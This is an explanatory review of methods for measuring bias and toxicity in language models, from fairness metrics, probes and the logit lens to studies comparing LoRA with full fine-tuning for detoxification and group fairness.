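The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy. For the first classifier, it is 80% minus 62%, or 18 points. Worst-group accuracy is the lower figure, 62%. Both are worth reporting because a classifier that was right 60% of the time for each group would have no gap but would be less accurate for both groups.

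Two other common measures look at which posts the classifier flags. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, define both. Write $f=1$ for a flagged post, $Y=1$ for a post that really is hateful, and $G$ for the group. The demographic parity difference (DPD) compares how often the classifier flags each group's posts, whether or not it is right to do so. The equalized odds difference (EOD) makes the comparison separately for hateful and harmless posts and takes the larger result:

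$$\text{DPD} = \big|P(f=1\mid G=a) - P(f=1\mid G=b)\big|$$

$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y\in\{0,1\}} \big|P(f=1\mid Y=y,\,G=a) - P(f=1\mid Y=y,\,G=b)\big|$$

Each classifier is perfectly fair by one measure and clearly unfair by the other. The first flags half the posts about each group, so its DPD is 0. But it flags 20% of the harmless posts about group A and 42.5% of those about group B, so its EOD is 0.225. The second flags 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones for both groups, so its EOD is 0. Its DPD is 0.24 because fewer of the posts about group B were hateful.

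For moderation the second classifier is surely better, since the first flags both groups equally often only by making more mistakes about group B. Demographic parity makes more sense where the aim is equal representation, and Ding and colleagues give hiring and loans as examples. The two metrics also gave different results when Ding and colleagues trained a small vision model to tell gender from photographs of faces. LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning by EOD but equally fair by DPD.

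Das and colleagues use two accuracy-based measures whose names could mislead. Their "accuracy parity" is the accuracy gap described above, so a higher figure means less parity. Their "harmful bias gap" is the absolute difference in accuracy between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one on the same group. It does not compare groups, and a large gap can mean that the LoRA model is more accurate.

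All of these results depend on how the researcher defines the groups. Ding and colleagues warn that a model could treat religions equally and races equally and still do badly on posts about a combination of the two, such as posts about Asian atheists.

### Direct questions and association tests

Most text that a language model writes has no right answer to check it against, so researchers need other ways to detect stereotypes. The most direct tests question the model. One part of DecodingTrust, a collection of safety and fairness tests, measures how often a model agrees with stereotypical statements. BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, has the model read a scene and answer a question about the people in it. Some scenes give too little information to answer, so a model that picks the stereotyped person has relied on a stereotype. Other scenes contain the answer, and BBQ tests whether the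 model gives a stereotyped answer instead. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet test for stereotypes less directly, by measuring whether a model prefers stereotypical wording to an anti-stereotypical alternative.

Direct questions miss any stereotype that a model has learned not to state. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models what Chilean surnames suggested about a person's university and school. When the models could reply that a surname did not provide enough information, four of them did so every time. When they had to divide 100 points among the possible answers, all eight, including those four, gave high-status answers more points for elite surnames than for equally unusual surnames without elite associations.

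Association tests avoid asking for an opinion. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which imitates a psychological test of people's automatic associations. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, describe the procedure. A researcher picks two sets of target words, such as career words $X$ and family words $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words $A$ and female words $B$. For each target word $w$, the association score is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

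$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The effect size is the mean score of the career words minus the mean score of the family words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If career words averaged 0.06 and family words −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the effect size would be 1.25. The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, extends the method to whole sentences.

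The result depends on the quality of the word lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that an existing Spanish version had kept English names such as Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish and sound upper-class. Its words for science and for art were also nearly all grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, so a test built on these lists partly measures Spanish grammar.

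A researcher can also look for associations in a model's writing, as Kumar and colleagues did with their fill-in-the-blank sentences about caste. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) therefore separates the question of whether a bias is in a model's internal representations or its output from the question of whether the model expresses it openly or covertly. Covert bias can exist entirely in the output.

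### Answer preferences that look like bias

Many bias tests are multiple-choice because the probabilities of "A" and "B" are easy to compare. A model that tends to give "A" a higher probability, whatever the answer says, can look prejudiced on these tests.

Ding and colleagues ran into this problem with models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 Yelp reviews chosen because they gave little clue to the author's gender, then asked the models to guess it. The fully fine-tuned Mistral answered "Yes" for 98% of the reviews when asked whether a man had written them, and for nearly 100% when asked whether a woman had. A rank-8 LoRA version answered "Yes" for 3% and 4%, respectively. Asking only about men would have suggested a very large difference in gender bias between the two methods, but the real difference was in how readily each model answered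 "Yes" to either question.

Having the model answer with a letter worked no better. On one question, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 chose A every time, even after Ding and colleagues changed what the letters stood for. When they changed the order of the letters, it switched to B 96% of the time, so in this case it seems to have preferred a position to a letter. Replacing the letters with numbers or emojis did not solve the problem either.

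In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate a preference for certain answer letters from a preference for certain positions in 20 models. They measured how much each model's success in finding the correct answer varied with whether it was labelled A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, the standard deviation across the letters was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters but only 1.0 when they removed them, which suggests that the letters caused most of the variation. Some other models kept a strong preference for a position even without letters. These preferences can have a large effect on scores. An early Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 68% when the right answer was always A and 41% when it was always D.

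The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in different orders and average the results. This cancels out the preference, but the average can still be meaningless. A model that always picks A would score 50% for men and 50% for women and look unbiased, even though the test would not have measured anything about gender. A study should therefore also report how often the model's choice changes with the order. Another option is to read the model's full written answer instead of the probability of its first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust when tested this way.

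Ding and colleagues settled on having the model complete a sentence about the reviewer with "male" or "female". This reduced the problem, but the results still depended on how the sentence was worded. The fully fine-tuned Llama-2 base model chose "male" for 10% of the reviews with one wording and 97% with another. A gender bias that varies this much with the wording is hard to attribute to the training method.

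### The logit lens

Internal measures may avoid these problems because they do not depend on the model's final answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, the hidden state, for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

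The logit lens applies this last step early. A researcher takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as though it were the final one:

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, norm is its usual rescaling of the final hidden state, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This gives a provisional next-token guess for each layer. For the prompt "She should work as a", a researcher could see at which layer a demeaning job first becomes the top guess, and whether a later layer replaces it. Das and colleagues used the lens in this way to compare original and detoxified models. They also recorded the entropy of each guess, which is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens.

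If a middle layer's guess is toxic but the final output is not, that would suggest that fine-tuning changed only the later steps and left the association in place. The method is better at suggesting this explanation than at proving it. Training optimises only the final output, so earlier layers may hold information in a form that the output matrix cannot read, and a toxic association could be present without appearing in the guesses. Low entropy does not show improvement, because a model can assign high probability to abusive text. Each picture covers only one prompt, so a striking example needs support from a count over many prompts.

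### Linear probes

A probe tests whether hidden states contain a particular kind of information. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compares it with a threshold. The researcher tests the probe on new texts and often reports its AUC. This is the chance that the probe ranks a random text from one class above a random text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

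A probe's score depends heavily on the test texts, as Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They describe an auditor who trains a probe for gender. It reaches an AUC of 1 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On the same model, it scores 0.70 on realistic text, where about seven sentences in ten do not mention gender, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, a score indistinguishable from guessing.

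Hai and Li derive the best possible score. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that carry information about the group, $s$ the distance between the two groups' hidden states in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If the uninformative texts lie midway between the groups, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\Big) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\Big) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

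Suppose 30% of texts are informative and the groups are so far apart that both values of $\Phi$ are 1. In a random pair, both texts are informative 9% of the time and exactly one is 42% of the time, and the probe ranks all of these pairs correctly. Neither text is informative in the other 49% of pairs, so the probe gets half of them right by chance. It therefore ranks only 75.5% of all pairs correctly, even though the model separates the groups perfectly. With a weaker separation of one standard deviation and 400 test texts, Hai and Li's approximation implies that about a quarter of the texts must be informative for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting anything. They argue that an auditor who falls short of this should call the result "underpowered", not "unbiased".

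A model has to represent the difference between "he" and "she" to write correct English, so finding gender with a probe does not show that the model is biased in the sense of treating groups differently. Similarly, detecting toxicity with a probe in a detoxified model shows that the model still distinguishes abusive text from harmless text, which might help it avoid writing abuse. To show that this information affects the model's behaviour, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the output changes.

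A different kind of probe is tied somewhat more closely to behaviour because it predicts the model's answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used small neural networks to predict, from a model's hidden states as it reasoned about a question, whether it would choose a stereotyped answer. The paper scored these predictions against the model's own answers, not the correct ones. Agreement shows that the hidden states contain information about the coming answer, but it still doesn't show which part of them produces it.

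### Distance from the original model

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the next-token probabilities of two models on the same prompt, so it measures a change in output even though researchers often use it to explain what happened inside. With $P$ for the original model and $Q$ for the fine-tuned one, it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it generally changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. Researchers usually average it over many prompts.

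A large divergence shows that the model changed, but not whether it improved. Suppose, in an invented example, that the original model continues a prompt with an insult half the time and a polite word otherwise. One fine-tuned version reduces the insult to 20%, and another raises it to 80%. Using natural logarithms, both have a divergence of 0.22 from the original. A large improvement can also produce a small divergence. If a different prompt drew an insult 2% of the time and fine-tuning cut this to 0.01%, the insult would almost disappear, but the divergence would be only 0.09.

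Das and colleagues took a larger divergence from the original model as evidence that a detoxified model had learned more from its training data. The model may well have learned more, but it can also diverge by adopting a new writing style or forgetting something useful. A toxicity test is needed alongside the divergence measure to show what kind of change occurred.

### Whether internal bias predicts output bias

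Researchers have argued for years over how well bias inside a model predicts its behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word embeddings, deliberately made them more or less biased, and used them in systems that either worked out which person a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech. Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores, which measure bias in the embeddings, correlated moderately well with the systems' bias in a handful of conditions. In most conditions, the correlation was absent or negative.

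Part of the problem was that the two tests did not measure the same bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the output tests and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun systems' accuracy score (F1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other cases. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) did the opposite, taking an internal measure that had correlated strongly with output bias and calculating it on a different dataset. The correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$).

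Newer work on large language models reports much closer agreement. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured bias throughout as how much more often a model links an occupation to "he" than to "she". Across 40 occupations, the bias in four models' raw next-token probabilities correlated at 0.94 or more with the bias in their answers to prompts. Because next-token probabilities are a kind of output, this is weaker evidence about hidden states than it sounds. The amount of bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked the question in a prompt, but the pattern across occupations remained.

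Output measures do not always agree with each other either. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports an internal measure that correlated almost perfectly with one output measure on two Gemma models. But that output measure had a correlation of −0.6 with a second output measure, so no internal measure could track both. In Abdullah X's experiment, the models that most strongly associated surnames with status were not reliably the ones that favoured elite surnames when scoring otherwise identical applications. The correlation was 0.20, though with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the models hardly favoured anyone, so there was little variation for the associations to predict.

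Internal bias scores and output bias therefore seem to be linked in some settings, mainly where both tests concern the same bias, the same words and a similar task. The link is too unreliable to infer output bias from an internal score alone.

### The representational bias shift

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured whether fine-tuning had shifted a model's representation of a group, and whether its output had shifted too. This question is narrower than how biased the model is, and better suited to studying the toxicity and bias that remain after detoxification.

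The difficulty is that fine-tuning can distort the whole space of hidden states, so a vector from the original model may not be comparable with one from the fine-tuned model. Jeliński and colleagues solve this with anchor sentences, which work like landmarks. They use 1,000 neutral sentences, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines." For any sentence $x$, they average the hidden states of its tokens in the last layer to get a vector $e(x)$, and then describe the sentence by its similarity to each anchor:

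$$r(x) = \big[\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e(x),e(a_{1000}))\big]$$

Each model produces its own encodings of the anchors, so the first number in the list always means "similarity to anchor 1", however fine-tuning has changed the underlying space.

Next they take 50 neutral sentences about a group (for instance, that its members go to the park), 100 positive sentences about things like joy and love, and 100 negative ones about shame or pain. The bias score $B$ is the average distance from the group's sentences to the negative sentences minus their average distance to the positive ones, using these new lists of numbers. A higher score means that the group lies closer to the positive sentences. The representational bias shift is the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original:

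$$\Delta B = B_{\text{fine-tuned}} - B_{\text{original}}$$

In an invented example, a group starts at a distance of 1.0 from the positive sentences and 1.1 from the negative ones, so $B$ is 0.1. After fine-tuning, the distances are 1.2 and 1.1, so $B$ is −0.1 and $\Delta B$ is −0.2. The group has moved closer to the negative sentences relative to the positive ones, which Jeliński and colleagues read as an increase in bias.

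They tested this on instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on harmless data and once on partly harmful data, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 16. They then blended the weights of the two resulting versions in five proportions, which gave seven versions per model and method, including the original two. For each version they compared $\Delta B$ with the change in three output tests: harmful replies to prompts about social groups (WildGuardMix), agreement with stereotypes (DecodingTrust), and toxic continuations (ToxiGen). $\Delta B$ should fall as output bias rises, so the expected correlation is negative.

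| Output test | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Mistral, full | Mistral, LoRA | Gemma, full | Gemma, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | −0.68 | −0.65 | −0.67 | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| DecodingTrust | −0.84 | −0.75 | −0.82 | −0.77 | −0.34 | −0.14 (n.s.) |
| ToxiGen | −0.62 | −0.50 | −0.19 (n.s.) | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The correlation was statistically significant in 15 of the 18 settings (n.s. marks the others), and the strongest was −0.84, for Llama under full fine-tuning. The correlation was usually weaker under LoRA and depended more on the model. LoRA made only a modest difference for Llama and Mistral, but for Gemma the correlation disappeared on WildGuardMix and was too weak to be significant on DecodingTrust. Gemma may be poorly suited to this method, because two versions trained on the same data differed more in $\Delta B$ than two trained on different data.

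The correlations also include several groups from each model version as separate data points, although these points are not independent. When Jeliński and colleagues allowed for this, 14 settings still showed a clear link, seven under each training method. This makes the results look slightly less secure, but also weakens the case that LoRA in particular removes the link.

It is less certain that $\Delta B$ measures bias specifically. On WildGuardMix, $\Delta B$ correlated with Llama's output bias (0.68) only slightly more strongly than a measure of how far the model's representations had moved in any direction (0.67). Most of the versions had undergone some harmful training, so the amount of change alone predicted harm well. On DecodingTrust, $\Delta B$ had a much stronger correlation than the general measure (0.84 against 0.54).

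In a further experiment, Jeliński and colleagues trained 21 new versions of Llama on data in which the share from the harmful set ranged from 0% to 100%. Average $\Delta B$ dropped from 0.27 to −0.02 as soon as that share reached 10%, then changed much less. Among the versions trained with some harmful data, the correlation between $\Delta B$ and DecodingTrust was only about −0.22. So $\Delta B$ can detect harmful fine-tuning but is a poor guide to how much there was, and the researchers do not claim that it can identify which groups are affected.

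An audit with this method takes about three minutes, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the output tests, but the auditor needs access to the hidden states of both models.

The study did not test detoxification directly. The closest case is the Llama trained only on harmless data, whose $\Delta B$ of 0.27 suggests a large improvement. Its harmfulness score on WildGuardMix fell by 0.05, but its stereotype score on DecodingTrust rose by 0.04. $\Delta B$ also cannot measure how much bias remains, because it only compares a model with its starting point. A value near zero could come from a model that started with no bias or from one that kept all its bias.

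## Comparisons of low-rank and full fine-tuning

The claim that LoRA leaves more toxicity behind than full fine-tuning dates from May 2024, when Das and colleagues published two sets of experiments. In one, they tried to detoxify language models with each method. In the other, they trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative and compared accuracy on the two classes. In the same month, Ding and colleagues reported that LoRA did not consistently make models less fair. They did not try to detoxify models, so the two papers conflict directly only over accuracy across groups.

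### The detoxification experiment

Das and colleagues used HONEST prompts about gender and sexual orientation to study Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B. They fine-tuned each model on harmless replacements Tulu had generated, five for each toxic completion. They made five detoxified versions of each model with LoRA, at ranks 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64, and one with full fine-tuning. They then used Tulu to judge the completions of every version.

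The low-rank versions kept most of the original toxic behaviour, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. Das and colleagues show this in bar charts without counts, so the exact size of the difference is hard to determine. Full fine-tuning also did better when they repeated the OPT experiment with prompts that named a race as well as a gender.

Das and colleagues then used the logit lens to see how the models arrived at their completions. The original OPT completed "She should work as a" with toxic text. At rank 2, the LoRA version made the same next-token predictions as the original, with very similar confidence. As the rank rose, the predictions moved closer to those of the fully fine-tuned model, but the toxic behaviour remained at rank 16. Das and colleagues considered rank 16 well beyond normal practice, though most of the later studies described below used 32 or more. Llama-2 behaved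 similarly on a prompt about a trans man's job, where only the higher ranks gave harmless completions.

Those examples are single prompts, but the KL divergence is measured over many. For Llama-2, the divergence from the original model increased with LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning produced a much larger divergence than LoRA at any rank tested.

These results are what we would expect if LoRA had simply changed the models less. They don't show that a low-rank adapter is unable to detoxify a model. Das and colleagues themselves suggest that rank affects the "rate of convergence" towards the fully fine-tuned model. If so, a low-rank adapter could catch up with more training.

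### Weaknesses in the design

Das and colleagues trained the models very little, making one pass through the data with 256 examples per weight update. If each of HONEST's 420 gender prompts had produced one toxic completion, Tulu's replacements would have made 2,100 examples, or about eight updates. The prompts about sexual orientation would have added some more. All versions also used the same learning rate, which may have suited full fine-tuning better than LoRA.

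Das and colleagues also seem to have tested the models on the prompts used for training. They describe no separate test prompts, and they say the training aimed to reduce toxicity in response to "these prompts". A fully fine-tuned model could therefore have scored well by memorising some of Tulu's answers. But the overlap also makes LoRA's failure more striking, because the low-rank versions still produced toxic text for prompts whose harmless answers they had been trained on. The most natural explanation is that they had barely learned the training data, whether because of their rank or because of the training settings.

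Tulu both generated the training answers and graded the results, which could also favour full fine-tuning, because a model that closely copied Tulu's style was likely to pass. Das and colleagues compared Tulu's verdicts with their own labels and found that it rarely flagged harmless text but flagged toxic text only when the toxicity was fairly high. Many of the sentences it missed are offensive only in some contexts. They concluded that LoRA retains more "blatant" toxicity, which is a narrower claim than that it retains more toxicity overall. Their instructions to Tulu also defined sexualized references as toxic, so some of what remained may have been sexual without being abusive.

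They checked Tulu against Perspective API, and Tulu agreed with their labels much better than Perspective API did, so it was a reasonable choice of judge for 2024. A second judge that had not generated the training answers would still have made the comparison more convincing.

Finally, Das and colleagues trained each version only once. Fine-tuning depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the results can vary a great deal between runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports this variation for the related task of training models to detect unsafe prompts. In one comparison, LoRA detected an average of 78.4% of the toxic prompts in a test set and full fine-tuning detected 72.4%, with a standard deviation between runs of more than 11 points for each method. With that much variation, a researcher who trained each version once would find full fine-tuning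 ahead more than a third of the time, despite its lower average. Toxic completions may vary less between runs, but Das and colleagues could not measure that variation with one run per version.

Das and colleagues found the same broad pattern in two models and with two sets of prompts, which makes it somewhat less likely that the results are due to chance. But repeating an experiment with the same judge and learning rate and no new test prompts would also repeat any error that these choices introduced.

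### Two other detoxification studies

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, also found this difference, using a different training objective and judge. They used DPO to train models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations in English, then used Perspective to score the models' outputs on toxic prompts in 17 languages.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model once with full fine-tuning and once with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The QLoRA version remained more toxic. This comparison avoids two of the problems above, because most of the test prompts were in languages absent from the training data and Perspective, not Tulu, scored the outputs. They used rank 64 for their larger QLoRA models, so even a fairly high rank may not have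 been enough to match full fine-tuning.

But they too gave both methods the same learning rate and number of steps. They attribute the difference to QLoRA training far fewer weights in that time. QLoRA's compression could also have contributed. They show the result only in a chart.

Their main experiments fit this pattern, though they compare different models. The figures below are the shares of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, averaged over the 17 languages:

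| Model | Training method | Before | After | Share of original rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | Full | 46.8% | 3.9% | 8% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | Full | 45.6% | 6.3% | 14% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | QLoRA | 49.2% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Llama2 7B | QLoRA | 55.5% | 21.4% | 39% |
| Llama3 8B | QLoRA | 64.2% | 20.1% | 31% |
| Aya-23 8B | QLoRA | 56.8% | 23.2% | 41% |

The QLoRA models kept a much larger share of their toxicity than the fully fine-tuned models, even though Li and colleagues trained them for up to 20 passes through the data instead of five. The QLoRA models were also four to six times larger, and larger models could be harder to detoxify.

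An earlier study suggests that size is not the whole explanation. In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues detoxified models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters by training them further on harmless text (*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*). Before this training, 57% to 59% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, whatever the model's size. After full fine-tuning on the most effective training text, the figure was 30% for the smallest model and 43% for the largest. But it was almost the same at 1.3 billion parameters (37%) and 8.3 billion (38%), roughly the range that Li and colleagues covered. The two studies used different training methods, so this is only a rough check.

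Wang and colleagues are also relevant because they compared full fine-tuning with two cheap methods. These were bottleneck adapters and prefix tuning, not LoRA.

Unlike Das and colleagues, Wang and colleagues wanted to know which method gave the best balance between low toxicity and low perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and detoxification usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they trained the parameter-efficient methods for longer, until perplexity was similar to that of the fully fine-tuned model. For the two largest models, they stopped training the adapters once toxicity was similar.

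| Model | Training text | Prompts with toxic output: full | With adapter | Perplexity: full | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | Filtered web text | 43% | 45% | 10.40 | 10.39 |
| 8.3B | Filtered web text | 45% | 45% | 8.12 | 7.99 |
| 8.3B | Model's own text | 38% | 38% | 8.91 | 8.88 |
| 530B | Filtered web text | 49% | 49% | 7.32 | 6.69 |
| 530B | Model's own text | 43% | 41% | 7.86 | 7.22 |

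At 1.3 billion parameters, the adapters left slightly more toxicity than full fine-tuning. The table shows the result for the largest adapter. Toxicity was 46% with the smallest adapter and 48% to 50% with prefix tuning, compared with 59% for the untreated model.

Wang and colleagues detoxified a 530-billion-parameter model by training it on text that it had written itself, filtered for toxicity. Full fine-tuning raised its perplexity from 6.27 to 7.86, while an adapter raised it only to 7.22. The adapter version also scored 0.7 points higher on a set of ordinary language tasks. The study therefore favours adapters for very large models, but mainly because they harmed language ability less. Wang and colleagues deliberately matched the toxicity of the two versions, so the comparison provides little evidence about which method could have reduced it further.

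Training all of the largest model's weights for five passes instead of three lowered the toxic share from 43% to 39%. But perplexity rose to 9.63, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell to 58.8%, compared with 64.6% before detoxification.

These results suggest that, in the LoRA studies, a fully fine-tuned model may be less toxic than a LoRA model after the same number of steps simply because it has moved further from the original model, and it may also have lost more of its other abilities. Li and colleagues observed this trade-off with mGPT, where higher learning rates reduced toxicity more but made the text less fluent. A fair comparison would therefore plot toxicity against quality for several settings of each method. A developer choosing between the methods could then see whether LoRA leaves more toxicity at a given level of quality.

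### Accuracy on positive and negative reviews

The second argument against LoRA concerns the decisions models make. Das and colleagues trained GPT-2, BERT and OPT 1.3B to classify film reviews from IMDb and sentences from SST2, another sentiment dataset, as positive or negative. They removed some examples of one class, which they call the minority, and compared accuracy on the two classes to see how well the models coped with the imbalance.

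They describe these classes as "groups" and the results as evidence about fairness to underrepresented groups, but the classes are positive and negative reviews, not groups of people. IMDb has equal numbers of both, so they chose the positive reviews as the minority. A model that is worse at recognising positive reviews has a problem with unbalanced data, but it isn't biased in the sense used here. The result could still matter for people if, say, a model learned less from the few examples written by members of a small group, but this experiment did not test that.

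Their main results are the accuracy gaps between the two classes, in percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Balance label | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDb | 50/50 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-2, IMDb | 25/75 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, SST2 | 50/50 | 17.4 | 19.5 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, SST2 | 25/75 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| OPT, IMDb | 50/50 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
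| OPT, IMDb | 25/75 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| OPT, SST2 | 50/50 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| OPT, SST2 | 25/75 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Das and colleagues describe the labels as the balance between majority and minority. That can't be literally right, because "25/75" would make the minority three times as large as the majority. The labels probably give the percentages of the minority class removed and kept. This would explain why the gaps are larger in the "50/50" rows, where the models would have seen fewer minority examples.

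The OPT results on IMDb have a more serious problem. The two rows are identical, and so are the three other figures that the paper gives for each. Models trained on different amounts of data are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on all seven figures, so one row is probably a copying error, but nothing in the table shows which.

For GPT-2, LoRA had a larger accuracy gap than full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the gap usually shrank as the rank rose. For OPT, LoRA's gap ranged from 0.5 points smaller to 1.3 points larger than full fine-tuning's. With one run each, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The finding that low rank leads to "much higher accuracy gaps" therefore depends almost entirely on GPT-2 and BERT. For BERT, Das and colleagues report an even stronger effect but give only curves.

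Even for GPT-2, a wider gap did not always mean that LoRA was worse for the minority class. The paper also compares the two methods' accuracy on that class alone. In the 25/75 row for IMDb, the rank-2 model and the fully fine-tuned model differed by 4.9 points on the minority class. That accounts for most of the 5.8-point difference between their gaps, which fits the claim that LoRA did worse on the minority.

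On SST2, at rank 64 in the 25/75 row, LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on the minority class, but the gap between the classes was 7.5 points with LoRA and 2.1 with full fine-tuning. If both models did better on the majority class, as Das and colleagues say was typical, LoRA must have been 5.4 points more accurate on that class. The fully fine-tuned model then looks fairer only because it made more mistakes on the majority class.

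Das and colleagues also found that GPT-2 separated positive from negative reviews more decisively at higher ranks. Like the KL divergence, this suggests the low-rank models had learned less from the data. A model that has not finished learning often gives the more common answer, and that alone could produce a gap between the classes.

### Fairness as a side effect

Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether LoRA reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Earlier research had found that pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, can have this effect, and LoRA also limits what a model can learn.

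They argued that the fine-tuning task should not itself teach the model to be fair, because the result might then not show how the method would affect fairness on other tasks. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to detect hate speech, using examples that teach it to recognise abuse but not to be equally accurate on posts about Muslims and posts about Christians. If the model is less accurate for one religion, that is a side effect of the training. In the detoxification experiment, by contrast, the purpose of the training was to make the output less toxic.

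The two papers' results on toxicity and fairness can both be right, because a method could do well on one test and badly on the other. If LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, it might fail to remove toxicity but also do less to upset whatever balance the model already has between groups.

The tests by Ding and colleagues were broader than the review experiment and compared results across groups of people. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, using four datasets of about 6,000 to 14,000 short texts aimed at people of different genders, races, religions and sexualities. They also fine-tuned two vision models, ViT-Base and the larger Swin-v2-Large, to judge age or gender from photographs of faces, and compared results by race. They used five random seeds and adjusted the rank where necessary so that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance.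 This prevented a LoRA model from looking unfair merely because it had learned the task less well.

LoRA was usually about as accurate as full fine-tuning for every group, including the one with the lowest accuracy. In hate-speech detection, the method that looked fairer could depend on the base model. The clearest evidence against LoRA was that, with ViT-Base, it predicted the ages of Black people less accurately than full fine-tuning did. That difference disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, and Ding and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model may make the choice of method matter less.

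Calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, was similar for LoRA and full fine-tuning, including for the groups with the worst calibration. But LoRA's predictions clustered more around complete certainty.

Rank had little effect either. ViT-Base classified gender from faces with about the same accuracy and fairness from rank 0 to rank 768. But rank 0 presumably means that only the newly added output layer was trained. If that was enough, the task required almost no change to the model and is a weak test of rank's effect. Ding and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on translation with Mistral, varying the rank from 1 to 4,096. Once the rank was high enough for good translation, raising it further had little effect on fairness.

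Ding and colleagues came closest to testing an intended correction in their experiment on translation from Turkish to English. Turkish pronouns do not indicate gender, so the model has to choose "he" or "she". They trained Llama-2 and Mistral on translations in which the choice was balanced across occupations. Both models learned to make balanced choices as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but choosing between two pronouns is far simpler than avoiding abuse in open-ended text.

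They also trained the models on translations in which the pronouns always followed the stereotype. The models picked up much of this bias with both methods. Mistral became about equally biased with either method, but Llama-2 became less biased with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The Llama-2 result would be expected if LoRA sometimes learns less from its training data, which was an advantage here because the data was biased.

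In the experiment with Yelp reviews, LoRA was no more biased than full fine-tuning, but the results varied so much with the wording of the question that they are only weak evidence.

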